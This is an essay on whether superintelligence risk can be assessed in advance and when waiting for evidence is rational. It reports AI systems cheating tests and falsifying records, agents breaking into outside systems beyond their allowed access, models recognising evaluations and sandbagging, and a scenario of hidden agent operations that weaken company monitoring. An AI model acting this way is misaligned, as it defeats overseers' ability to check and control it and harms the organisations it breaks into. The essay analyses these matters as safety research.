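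Researchers can study how AI systems pick up unwanted goals by experimenting on small ones. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a program learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end, so it learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Moving the coin in about 2% of training rounds fixed the problem. It is encouraging that such a small change worked, but the researchers had to notice that the coin was always in the same place. If a superintelligence picked up an unwanted goal from a regularity that nobody had noticed, its developers wouldn't know what to vary.

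The charge of weak evidence applies to both sides. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who expect AI systems to have alien preferences, offer no theory that data could refute. That objection is fair, but refuting an argument for scheming does not show that scheming is improbable. Belrose and Pope do offer some evidence against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions in which small changes to the input produce only small changes in the output, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply once it could escape. This is a reason to think scheming less likely, but it does not justify a figure as low as 0.1%.

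### Why power is useful for most goals

Another argument, made by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and by Bostrom in 2012, is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Whether a system's goal is to cure cancer or make paperclips, it will do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. This idea is called instrumental convergence. If it is right, people can predict the most dangerous part of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

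Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. Their model has an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V** is the most total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s*. E is the average over all the sets of rewards the agent might have. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Roughly, a state has more power if it lets the agent do well under many different sets of rewards.

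A small example shows how this leads to avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two states there. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them. In the other four, a patient agent enters the room. If the room had 99 states, each with a different reward, shutdown would be best in only one in a hundred arrangements. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that most ways of rearranging the rewards favour keeping more options open.

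In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that this falls far short of showing that AI systems would overpower humanity. Power can be useful to an agent that does not pursue it, and an agent can pursue some power without going to extremes. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In Turner's model, power only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which even an agent that wanted only to save the whales would seek.

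Thorstad also replaces the model's shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most sets of rewards favour going there. Developers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then we can infer little from the number of states about what a real agent would choose. As in Bertrand's problem, the result depends on how the modeller divides up the possibilities.

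Rearranging an agent's rewards also does not show how the agent is likely to turn out. In Thorstad's example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who prefers robbery, but that does not mean Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but it does not make him any more dangerous.

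These objections show that the theorem does not prove takeover, but a more modest argument does not need it. An agent with a long task, and too little concern for the people in its way, has a reason to keep itself running and gain more resources. Thorstad refuses to rob banks because he has the kind of concern that an AI system might lack. He thinks language models already understand morality well. When he told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours. This shows that the model understood why the plan was wrong, which makes Russell's example less plausible, but a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do. Most of Vaid's agents copied an accepted cheat even though their instructions forbade tricks.

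On the other hand, Thorstad is right that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal involves anything close to a goal of disempowering humanity, and many of the best-known cases involve very simple systems. But Thorstad is testing an argument for a permanent, existential catastrophe, and a system could seriously harm society while seeking far less power than it would need to disempower humanity.

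Rapid self-improvement would increase the possible harm. MIRI expects AI systems to improve themselves in a feedback loop, and cites the game of Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Go is a favourable case for speed, because a program can play itself millions of times and the winner is always clear. Thorstad disputed the idea of explosive self-improvement in a separate paper in 2025. The outcome depends largely on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. If the first round adds 10 points of ability and every later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points, but if every round adds 10% more than the last, there is no such limit.

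A feedback loop would leave people less time to notice and correct a bad property, so mistakes about goals would do more damage. It would not by itself make harm more likely than benefit, since a well-meaning system could improve just as fast.

### Institutions and obedient systems

A superintelligence could also harm society while doing exactly what people told it to do. Societies have adapted their institutions to familiar conditions through long trial and error. Governments raise much of their revenue from taxes on wages, and courts rely on lawsuits being too expensive to bring over trivial disputes. If these conditions suddenly change, the institutions may stop working, just as a random adjustment to a well-tuned engine is more likely to harm it than improve it.

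The comparison has two weaknesses. Many institutions are badly tuned, so change has plenty of room to improve them. And people do not adopt technology at random, because they mostly choose what helps them. But a buyer's choice does not protect other people, or protect the buyer from effects that appear later. For example, users in OpenAI's small trial seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o. The case for expecting more harm than good is therefore strongest for side effects, especially those that affect people who had no say in how others used the system.

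Suppose a thousand firms each ask an obedient superintelligence to cut their costs, and it does so legally and well. Together, the firms might replace so many workers that the government can no longer pay for pensions out of wage taxes. No firm asked for this, and examining the system's goals would not have revealed it, because its only goal was to help each firm. The effect comes from how many people use the system and what they ask for.

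Side effects differ from deliberate misuse, in which somebody wants the harm. Hunt, in Scientific American, considers malicious use of AI a more likely near-term risk than a runaway system. In both side effects and misuse, the system obeys, so the objections to goal-counting and to power-seeking theorems do not apply. Making systems obedient could even increase the side effects, because people would trust them with more.

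The argument from institutions gives a reason to expect trouble while conditions are changing, but it does not show that society will be worse off once it has adapted. A superintelligence might also help people design better institutions, if governments could use that help quickly enough.

### When losses weigh more than gains

Even if good and bad surprises were equally likely, society might still have reason to avoid the gamble. An extra dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, and losing half of one's resources usually hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. Economists often model this by treating welfare as the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of welfare.

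Suppose society has 100 units of resources, and superintelligence is equally likely to raise that to 150 or cut it to 50. The average is still 100. But if welfare is the logarithm of resources, average welfare is ½ ln 150 + ½ ln 50, which is what society would get from having √(150 × 50), or about 87 units, for certain. Society would therefore be better off keeping its 100, even though harm is no more likely than benefit.

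But the possible gains from superintelligence may be much larger than that. An even chance of 300 or 50 units is worth as much as √(300 × 50), or about 122, units for certain, so society should accept it. Under logarithmic welfare, a doubling balances a halving, so an even chance of halving is worth taking if the good outcome is better than a doubling. With outcomes of 300 and 50, society should take the gamble even if the chance of the bad outcome were as high as 61%.

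The result changes again if the bad outcome is close to total ruin. If it leaves 1 unit instead of 50, society should accept no more than a 19% chance of it in exchange for a chance at 300. If it leaves a ten-thousandth of a unit, the limit is about 7%. If it leaves nothing, welfare is minus infinity and no finite gain could justify any risk. That cannot be right as a general rule, since people reasonably accept tiny risks of death whenever they cross a road. The acceptable risk of extinction therefore depends on how low a welfare value we assign to extinction, and the logarithmic formula doesn't determine that value.

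The weight of losses is therefore a good reason for caution when the possible gains are modest or the possible losses are close to total. Otherwise, taking the risk can be the better choice. The example also treats society as one person with one pile of resources, although the gains and losses may fall to different people.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

A threshold such as 19% is useful only to someone who can estimate the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can estimate it well enough to guide governments. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past cases of human extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid by combining the record of small impacts with physics, but there is no comparable theory of how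 AI will develop. Estimates of the extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement.

Personal estimates of these probabilities differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts on AI and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave a figure close to zero. Hunt and Yampolskiy were even further apart on what safety research could achieve. Yampolskiy thought it might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to 2%, and Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

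A forecaster's past success does not show whether to believe their estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. One reports it accurately, while the other never gives a figure below 1%, and so would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Telling them apart reliably would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method, and around a trillion with another.

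Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. They think that people who want to limit others' freedom have to justify their estimates. One reader made the good point that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restrictions would probably increase it, and that policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. Allowing development to continue also exposes people to a risk they have not agreed to, so those who want to allow it have to justify their estimates too.

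Lohn's method at least shows how much evidence lies behind an estimate, which a single probability does not. An expert who says 25% may have strong evidence on both sides, and assign 0.25 to belief in catastrophe and 0.75 to belief in its absence. Another may have almost no evidence, and assign 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.003 to its absence and the remaining 0.996 to ignorance. Both give the same odds, one to three, but the plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second. A government might reasonably pay for research in the second case, because much remains to be learned. Lohn admits that these figures are still attempts to measure something nobody can measure. High plausibility is also common, since anything that nobody has studied will have it.

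### Which versions of the argument survive

Ignorance of a superintelligence's properties is not in itself a reason to expect either harm or safety. Showing that extinction is likely requires evidence about how training shapes goals, which neither a count of possible goals nor Turner's theorem provides. If developers found that capable systems kept pursuing unwanted goals despite training, or resisted correction to protect those goals, the argument from power would become much stronger. Without such evidence, the argument describes a way things could go badly wrong, which is enough to justify investigating it.

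The argument about obedient systems assumes only that people will use superintelligence widely and that institutions adapt slowly. It predicts disruption, though not exactly what kind, and does not depend on any estimate of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that forecasts of economic and social effects could be useful, and that governments can prepare for economic disruption on weaker evidence than they would need to stop AI development.

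The argument from the weight of losses still favours caution when a loss would be nearly total and its probability is more than tiny, but it does not justify rejecting every gamble with an unknown outcome. For anyone who accepts the argument, it matters a lot whether researchers can narrow the range of plausible outcomes before a superintelligence exists.

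## Can the properties be learned before such a system exists?

Waiting for more knowledge makes sense only if it arrives early enough for precautions to take effect. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that he expected full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he said it could take ten or twenty. Before then, people can try to learn its properties by extending trends from weaker models, testing existing models, reasoning from theory, or studying past incidents.

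### Trends in what models can do

The best-known trend comes from METR, which gives AI models software tasks and compares the results with how long people take on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with about a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called this the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. It also says that engineers and business people constantly repost METR's graph as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers.

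Such a trend can give a rough date for an ability that somebody is measuring, but the date depends heavily on the assumed rate of growth. Suppose the best model can finish a task that takes a person one working day. A task that takes a person a month is about twenty times as long. If the time horizon triples every year, models will reach it in ln 20 / ln 3, or about 2.7 years. If it grows tenfold every year, they will reach it in 1.3 years. A precaution that takes two years to set up would be ready in time only if growth is the slower of the two.

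It is also unclear how far the trends apply outside the subjects in which people measure them. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other work. Irving's largest uncertainty about timing is whether models will stay much better at checkable tasks than at tasks that need judgement, intuition and long-term planning.

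In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from past forecasts that people may not know when superintelligence will arrive until it is too late to act. They note that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. Forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. In all these examples, progress outran the forecasts, so they do not show how often forecasters expect too much, but they do show that a distant forecast is a poor reason to relax.

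Even a perfect forecast of a system's abilities would leave out most of what people want to know, because nobody has data showing how it will behave once people can no longer stop it.

### Tests of current models

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to try to find an upper limit to the model's abilities quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not find the limit without more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was a roughly on-trend advance and probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and misjudged which information mattered.

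Passing a test shows that a model has the ability tested, but a model that fails may lack the ability, may have needed better tools or instructions, or may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Once models pass nearly all of a test, it no longer shows how much further their abilities go. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate AI research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Tests of ability are therefore becoming less informative at a time when their results matter more.

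Behavioural tests have a different weakness because a model may recognise them. Suppose evaluators think a model is equally likely to be well behaved or to misbehave in 20% of situations like those they test. If the badly behaved model cannot recognise a test, it will pass ten in a row with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. Ten passes should therefore cut the evaluators' probability that the model is bad from 50% to about 10%. Now suppose the badly behaved model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. It then fails only 2% of tests and passes ten in a row with probability 0.98^10, or about 82%. After ten passes, the evaluators should still think there is about a 45% chance that the model is bad. They would need about 110 passes to reduce that to 10%. If every test has the same giveaway, running more of them will not help.

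METR (2026) raised this worry when it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage people's work. It thought the model's awareness of tests might have weakened Anthropic's results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR's confidence in the model rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, which is good evidence but is available only after a model is released.

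Confusion about tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A model that believes nothing is real may do things it would otherwise refuse, so evaluators cannot take bad behaviour in a test at face value either.

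### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to infer an overall level of risk from such evidence. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that their known faults should do little harm. It also considers the models very unlikely to have an undiscovered severe fault that affects their behaviour everywhere, and bases this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the current ones. It adds that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if these claims were wrong. Anthropic admits that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

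Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. METR gave its opinion on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

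The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither. METR's conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but provides very little evidence about their successors, because limited ability is a safeguard and developers are working to make models more capable. The doubt about methods is more serious, because a "low" result is no evidence if the method would return it whether the risk was low or high.

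### What theory can add

Theory can describe systems that nobody has built. Irving now runs research at Resolution, a nonprofit he co-founded. It plans to use mathematical models and scaled-down experiments to reproduce the problems that arise when a system is more capable than the people supervising it. This research might show that one family of training methods works while another fails at a particular obstacle, and a company could then abandon the second family before relying on it. That would be a more modest result than proving that any system is safe, which Resolution does not necessarily expect to do.

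Irving's example of the problem is Lyndon Johnson, who could choose when to call a vote as majority leader of the US Senate. Johnson sat in the chamber watching senators come and go, and called the vote when absences gave him a majority. Irving thinks an equally skilled opponent could have exposed the trick and persuaded everyone to change the rule. In the AI equivalent, a second system as capable as the first would look for flaws in the first system's work and point them out to people. Mathematicians can study which rules would favour the honest side in such a contest without a superintelligence to observe.

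But a theorem applies to a real system only if the system meets the theorem's assumptions, and nobody can yet check this by looking inside a large network. Thorstad's Dreamland example showed how easily a result about power can reverse when someone redefines the model's states. Theory is also unlikely to reveal how millions of people will use a new technology. It does have an advantage over the other sources, because AI may speed it up. Irving expects models to propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and check proofs, so theoretical knowledge could grow along with the systems it concerns. He thinks companies have neglected theory because trial and error has worked so well for them.

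### Warning shots

A warning shot is a limited harmful event that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to respond. Unlike a test, it can reveal a property that nobody thought to look for. It is useful only if people notice it, understand it and act on it.

Developers can take months to notice what their AI systems have done. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three of the four break-ins described above. The search had missed a set of records, and the fourth break-in, from January, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. OpenAI was also slow to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI found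 out only when agents in a separate test broke into one of its own computing clusters and set off an alarm.

People also have to agree on what an incident means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its own incidents were best understood as the result of a configuration mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a convenient conclusion) and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

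Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research, called it a major warning shot in August 2026 and thought it might be the last. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when single agents altered a test or read an answer file, the attack felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was alarmed by how many agents had cooperated, how ambitious their cheating was and how hard they had worked to falsify their own records. She thought that after another jump of that size, agents might try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she expected them to be capable of this within about six months. Such an operation could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, and it would gain influence as the company handed more of its work to AI.

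"More than halfway" is an impression, since nobody can measure how close a takeover is. She has a stronger reason for doubting that another clear warning will come. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Later ones could hide better, and companies could play down what they found. If so, a year without warnings could mean either that the systems were safe or that they had become good at hiding. But the agents that cooperated in July left more than 70,000 messages and files, and a large group would find it harder to cooperate without leaving such traces.

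The public response to the attack was mixed. In *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that most newspapers gave the latest revelations a short article when they deserved banner headlines. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a personal essay, says its author had long counted on politicians and the public to crack down on AI companies once the dangers became real. The author saw little sign of a crackdown yet but thought the attack might still provoke one.

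### No fire alarm

In 2017, Yudkowsky argued that people who think it is too early to work on AI safety are in effect waiting for an event that will make it clear to everyone that the time has come, and that no such event will occur.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke began to fill a room while students answered a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt that there is a fire. A fire alarm removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will laugh at a person who leaves. He pointed out that this works even though an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under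 a door. In his view, AI would produce plenty of warning signs, but nothing would make it socially safe to react to them.

Yudkowsky's argument is about how people coordinate, so more evidence will not necessarily answer it. Events have gone somewhat better than he predicted, since tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. People can also try to create an alarm by agreeing in advance what they will react to. One of his readers suggested choosing a milestone and training people to respond to it, as schools do with fire drills.

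Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that might automate AI research. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Months after July, and with access to a great deal of private information, METR still could not say for certain whether they had. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), part of the difficulty was that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. The public knows less because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

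Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could be sure of putting the alarm in the right place, and they compare humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff edge in fog. A chimpanzee's brain, they write in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, is very similar to a human one but about a quarter of the size, and the human brain has no extra part for being very clever. Someone who examined only the brains could not tell which species would walk on the Moon. AI may have similar thresholds, and one candidate is the point at which AI systems can do all of AI research. They think a system could pass that point quietly inside a laboratory, with no earlier incident to warn anyone.

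Developers can run each new model and see what it does, which gives them an advantage over someone who can only examine brains. But running it may not be enough. Testing the first modern humans would not have revealed that their descendants would reach the Moon, because that also required people to accumulate shared knowledge over a very long time. Similarly, it is hard to tell from an afternoon's test of one copy of a model what a thousand copies can do together over a year. Reassuring tests of individual models therefore don't rule out an abrupt change in what models can do, though the comparison with humans doesn't show that such a change will happen or is near.

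### Learning by repeated correction

Most AI companies are betting that progress will be gradual enough for them to learn as they go. They expect weaker systems to show the same faults as stronger ones while the stakes are still low, so that developers can correct each fault and carry the correction forward. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had come to see artificial general intelligence as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems rather than a single moment, and that it would learn something from each system about the next. Irving recalls that Amodei sketched a similar idea on a blackboard around 2018, when both worked at OpenAI. Developers would train a model on a great deal of good behaviour and then scale it up, and the good behaviour would generalise.

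The incidents of 2026 give this view some support. Anthropic blamed its break-ins on motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. Weaker models had already shown both faults, and Anthropic had described them in documents it published with those models. By the end of August it was listing the changes it had made in response to the break-ins, which is how learning by correction should work.

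The same history also shows that knowing about a fault does not correct it. OpenAI had the same experience with flattery. Some faults also go unnoticed for a long time, even in systems that people use and study every day. According to the August commentary on Anthropic's risk report, a gap in one of the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse went unnoticed for eleven months. A correction may also remove only the visible form of a fault. If a developer trains a model until it stops cheating in tests, the model may have stopped cheating altogether or may have become better at recognising tests, and the scores would be the same either way.

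### Whether the lessons carry over

Pessimists accept that developers can learn from weaker systems, but they doubt that the lessons will still hold for a system that could take control from people, because no earlier system will have been in that position. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore argue that people have to succeed at the first critical attempt, which is the first time a system is capable enough that a serious failure could not be undone.

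Ordinary engineering gets much of its reliability from repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five works is 97%. If a first failure rules out further attempts, the chance stays at 50%. Irving makes the same contrast between ability and safety. When an experiment to improve a model's abilities fails, it produces a weak model, and the developers notice and try again. After a serious enough alignment failure, they might not be able to try again.

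Rehearsals on weaker systems can raise the chance of success at the first critical attempt, but only if the rehearsals resemble that attempt. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argued that people could still learn something useful from experiments and failures before it. Optimists and pessimists therefore disagree about whether results from systems that cannot take control also apply to systems that can.

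There are good reasons to think these properties might not be learned in advance. A scheming AI would behave well only until it could win a conflict with its developers. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that when an AI system tries to escape from a laboratory today, it can seem cute because it is nowhere near succeeding. The same drives would be more serious in a much more capable system. Supervision also changes, because people can correct a system's work only while they can tell good work from bad. Irving calls the move above human level a "phase shift" and points out that none of the companies' data comes from above that level.

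He saw a small version of the problem around 2022, when he worked at DeepMind on Sparrow, a model trained mainly to answer factual questions. Sparrow had learned fairly well to avoid racist statements. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions decently but readily wrote horribly racist poems. The team could see this at once and fix it. The example supports both sides, because it shows that good behaviour can fail to generalise to a new kind of task, and that such failures are easy to repair in a system that cannot resist.

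Irving concedes that models may generalise better as they improve, though he thinks companies rely on this too much. The line between systems that can and cannot take control may also be less sharp than the phrase "first critical attempt" suggests. On Cotra's account, agents would first keep a small hidden operation going and gain real power only later, and people might still catch them in between. A developer could learn a good deal from systems that could do some lasting harm but not take control, provided each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. If AI systems take over the work of AI research and progress becomes much faster, the steps between models could become too large for developers to learn this way.

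Researchers can already gather some evidence, because AI systems outperform their supervisors in some areas. They can check whether corrections made to one generation of models keep working in the next without adjustment. The most useful areas to test would be those where people find answers hard to check, since everyone will have that difficulty with a superintelligence. Repeated failures there would seriously weaken the optimistic case. If the corrections held for several generations, pessimists would have to explain why the next step should be different, though they could still answer that it would produce the first system able to win a conflict with people.

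In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay published in *Time* on October 3, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He did not claim that the figure was precise. He used it to convey that several of the most basic disagreements about AI safety remain open, and he does not expect them to be resolved until it is too late to change course. He concluded that people will have to act without the answers, and called for a pause in development. His work at Resolution assumes that research can still show which methods are likely to fail, even if it cannot settle who is right about superintelligence. Governments often act before an argument is settled, so these partial results could change what they do. Whether the results are worth waiting for depends on how much they would change the decision and on what could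 go wrong in the meantime.

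## When is it rational to wait for more information?

Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly with highways, dams and pollution in mind. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves a project if its expected gains exceed its expected losses. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that this rule approves irreversible projects too readily when people can expect to learn more about them later.

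Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, gives an example that could describe a dam. It costs 500 and brings in 200 in the first period. In the second, it brings in either 1,000 or nothing, with equal probability, and the discount rate is 10% per period. Building at once is worth −500 + 200 + (½ × 1,000)/1.1, or about 155. This is positive, so the usual rule is to build. But waiting one period to learn what the dam would earn, and building only if it would earn 1,000, is worth (½ × (1,000 − 500))/1.1, or about 227.

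Waiting is better here because the builder can't recover the money once the dam is built and because news is coming. If the builder could get the 500 back, the best plan would be to build at once and sell if the news was bad. If no news were coming, waiting would only lose the early income.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that people can easily confuse option value, the value of keeping a choice open, with the net benefit of waiting. Option value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the new information. Waiting can still be a mistake, because delay has disadvantages too. Arrow and Fisher themselves accepted that some irreversible projects should go ahead at once.

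### Waiting to build

Suppose a superintelligence would yield 10 units of benefit in each of two periods if it is safe, and cause a loss of 200 if it is harmful. The probability that it is harmful is *p*, and nobody can undo the decision to build it. Building now has an expected value of 20(1 − *p*) − 200*p*. If the developers wait one period and learn whether the system is harmful, they will build it only if it is safe, so waiting has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*). Waiting is better when *p* exceeds 10/210, or about 4.8%.

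At a risk of 7%, building now is worth 4.6 and waiting is worth 9.3. A planner who checked only that building had a positive expected value would build now and give up about half of what waiting would yield. At 3%, building now is worth 13.4 and waiting is worth only 9.7. Waiting a period and then building without new information would be worth 3.7, so the information is still valuable at 3%, but not enough to make up for the lost period.

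More generally, if *p* is the probability that the system is harmful, *b* is the benefit from one period of a safe system, and *L* is the loss from a harmful one, waiting one period is better when *p* exceeds *b*/(*b* + *L*). The total number of periods doesn't affect this threshold, because a one-period delay gives up only one period's benefit, even if a safe system would bring benefits for a thousand. Large eventual benefits are therefore a poor argument against a short delay, provided that the delay settles whether the system is safe.

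Waiting for a test may not be worthwhile if the test misses too many harmful systems. Suppose *p* is 10% and the developers have a test that catches a share *q* of harmful systems and passes every safe one. If they wait and then build whatever passes, the plan is worth 9 − 20(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* exceeds 0.55. Building at once is worth −2, so if *q* is below 0.55, the best choice is not to build at all. If the test also wrongly fails a fifth of safe systems, *q* has to exceed 0.64. Real tests could easily fall short. In the earlier example of a badly behaved model that recognised nine tests out of ten, a series of ten tests caught it only about 18% of the time.

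The example leaves out rivals. Suppose that if the careful developer waits, there is a chance *s* that a more careless one will build first, with a 20% risk of harm. The careless developer's system has an expected value of 20 × 0.8 − 200 × 0.2, or −24. With a perfect test, waiting is then worth 9(1 − *s*) − 24*s*, which is better than the −2 from building at once only if *s* is below a third. This is the strongest case for a careful developer to race, but it assumes that building first would stop the careless one. If both developers would pose the same risk, society never gains from the race, because waiting can at worst lead to the same −2 as building at once.

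The example also adds everyone's gains and losses together, although the people who would benefit from an early system may not be the people who bear the risk. And it assumes that developers can learn whether a system is safe without building and using it.

### Waiting to regulate while others build

Governments often face a different choice, because companies will build superintelligence even if no one knows whether it is safe. Suppose again that *p* is 10% and the loss is 200, and that a precaution costing 2 would halve the loss. Taking the precaution now reduces the expected loss from 20 to 10, for a net gain of 8.

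A government that waits for proof pays for the precaution only if the system turns out to be harmful, which has a probability of 0.1. If the proof comes in time, the government avoids a loss of 100 by spending 2, for a net gain of 98. If *r* is the probability that the proof comes in time, waiting is worth 0.1 × 98 × *r*, or 9.8*r*. Acting now is worth 0.1 × 100 − 2, or 8, so waiting is better only if *r* exceeds about 0.82. Such a high probability is hard to defend for a superintelligence, given the difficulties with tests and warning shots.

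The result depends on the risk and on how likely the early precaution is to work. If *p* is 3%, acting now is worth only 1, and waiting is better if *r* exceeds 0.34. At 2%, acting now is worth nothing, so the government may as well wait. To account for Lomasky's doubt that anyone can plan for something whose form is unknown, suppose a precaution designed today has only an even chance of working, while one designed after the evidence arrives is sure to work. Acting now is then worth 3, and waiting is better if *r* exceeds about 0.31.

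Some measures are worth taking even if a government prefers to wait. If compulsory incident reporting raised *r* from 0.5 to 0.7, it would add 9.8 × 0.2, or almost 2 units, to the value of waiting.

This example leaves out any harm the precaution does beyond its fixed cost. It also assumes that a government acts only once, now or later, when it could start with a weak measure and strengthen it. And it assumes that officials will act as soon as the evidence arrives, although companies that have built their business on a technology will resist.

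Someone can consistently want to delay building superintelligence and to regulate it soon. Both are meant to avoid an irreversible loss, and a modest rule is usually easier to repeal than a superintelligence is to withdraw.

### When the prospect of learning does not favour caution

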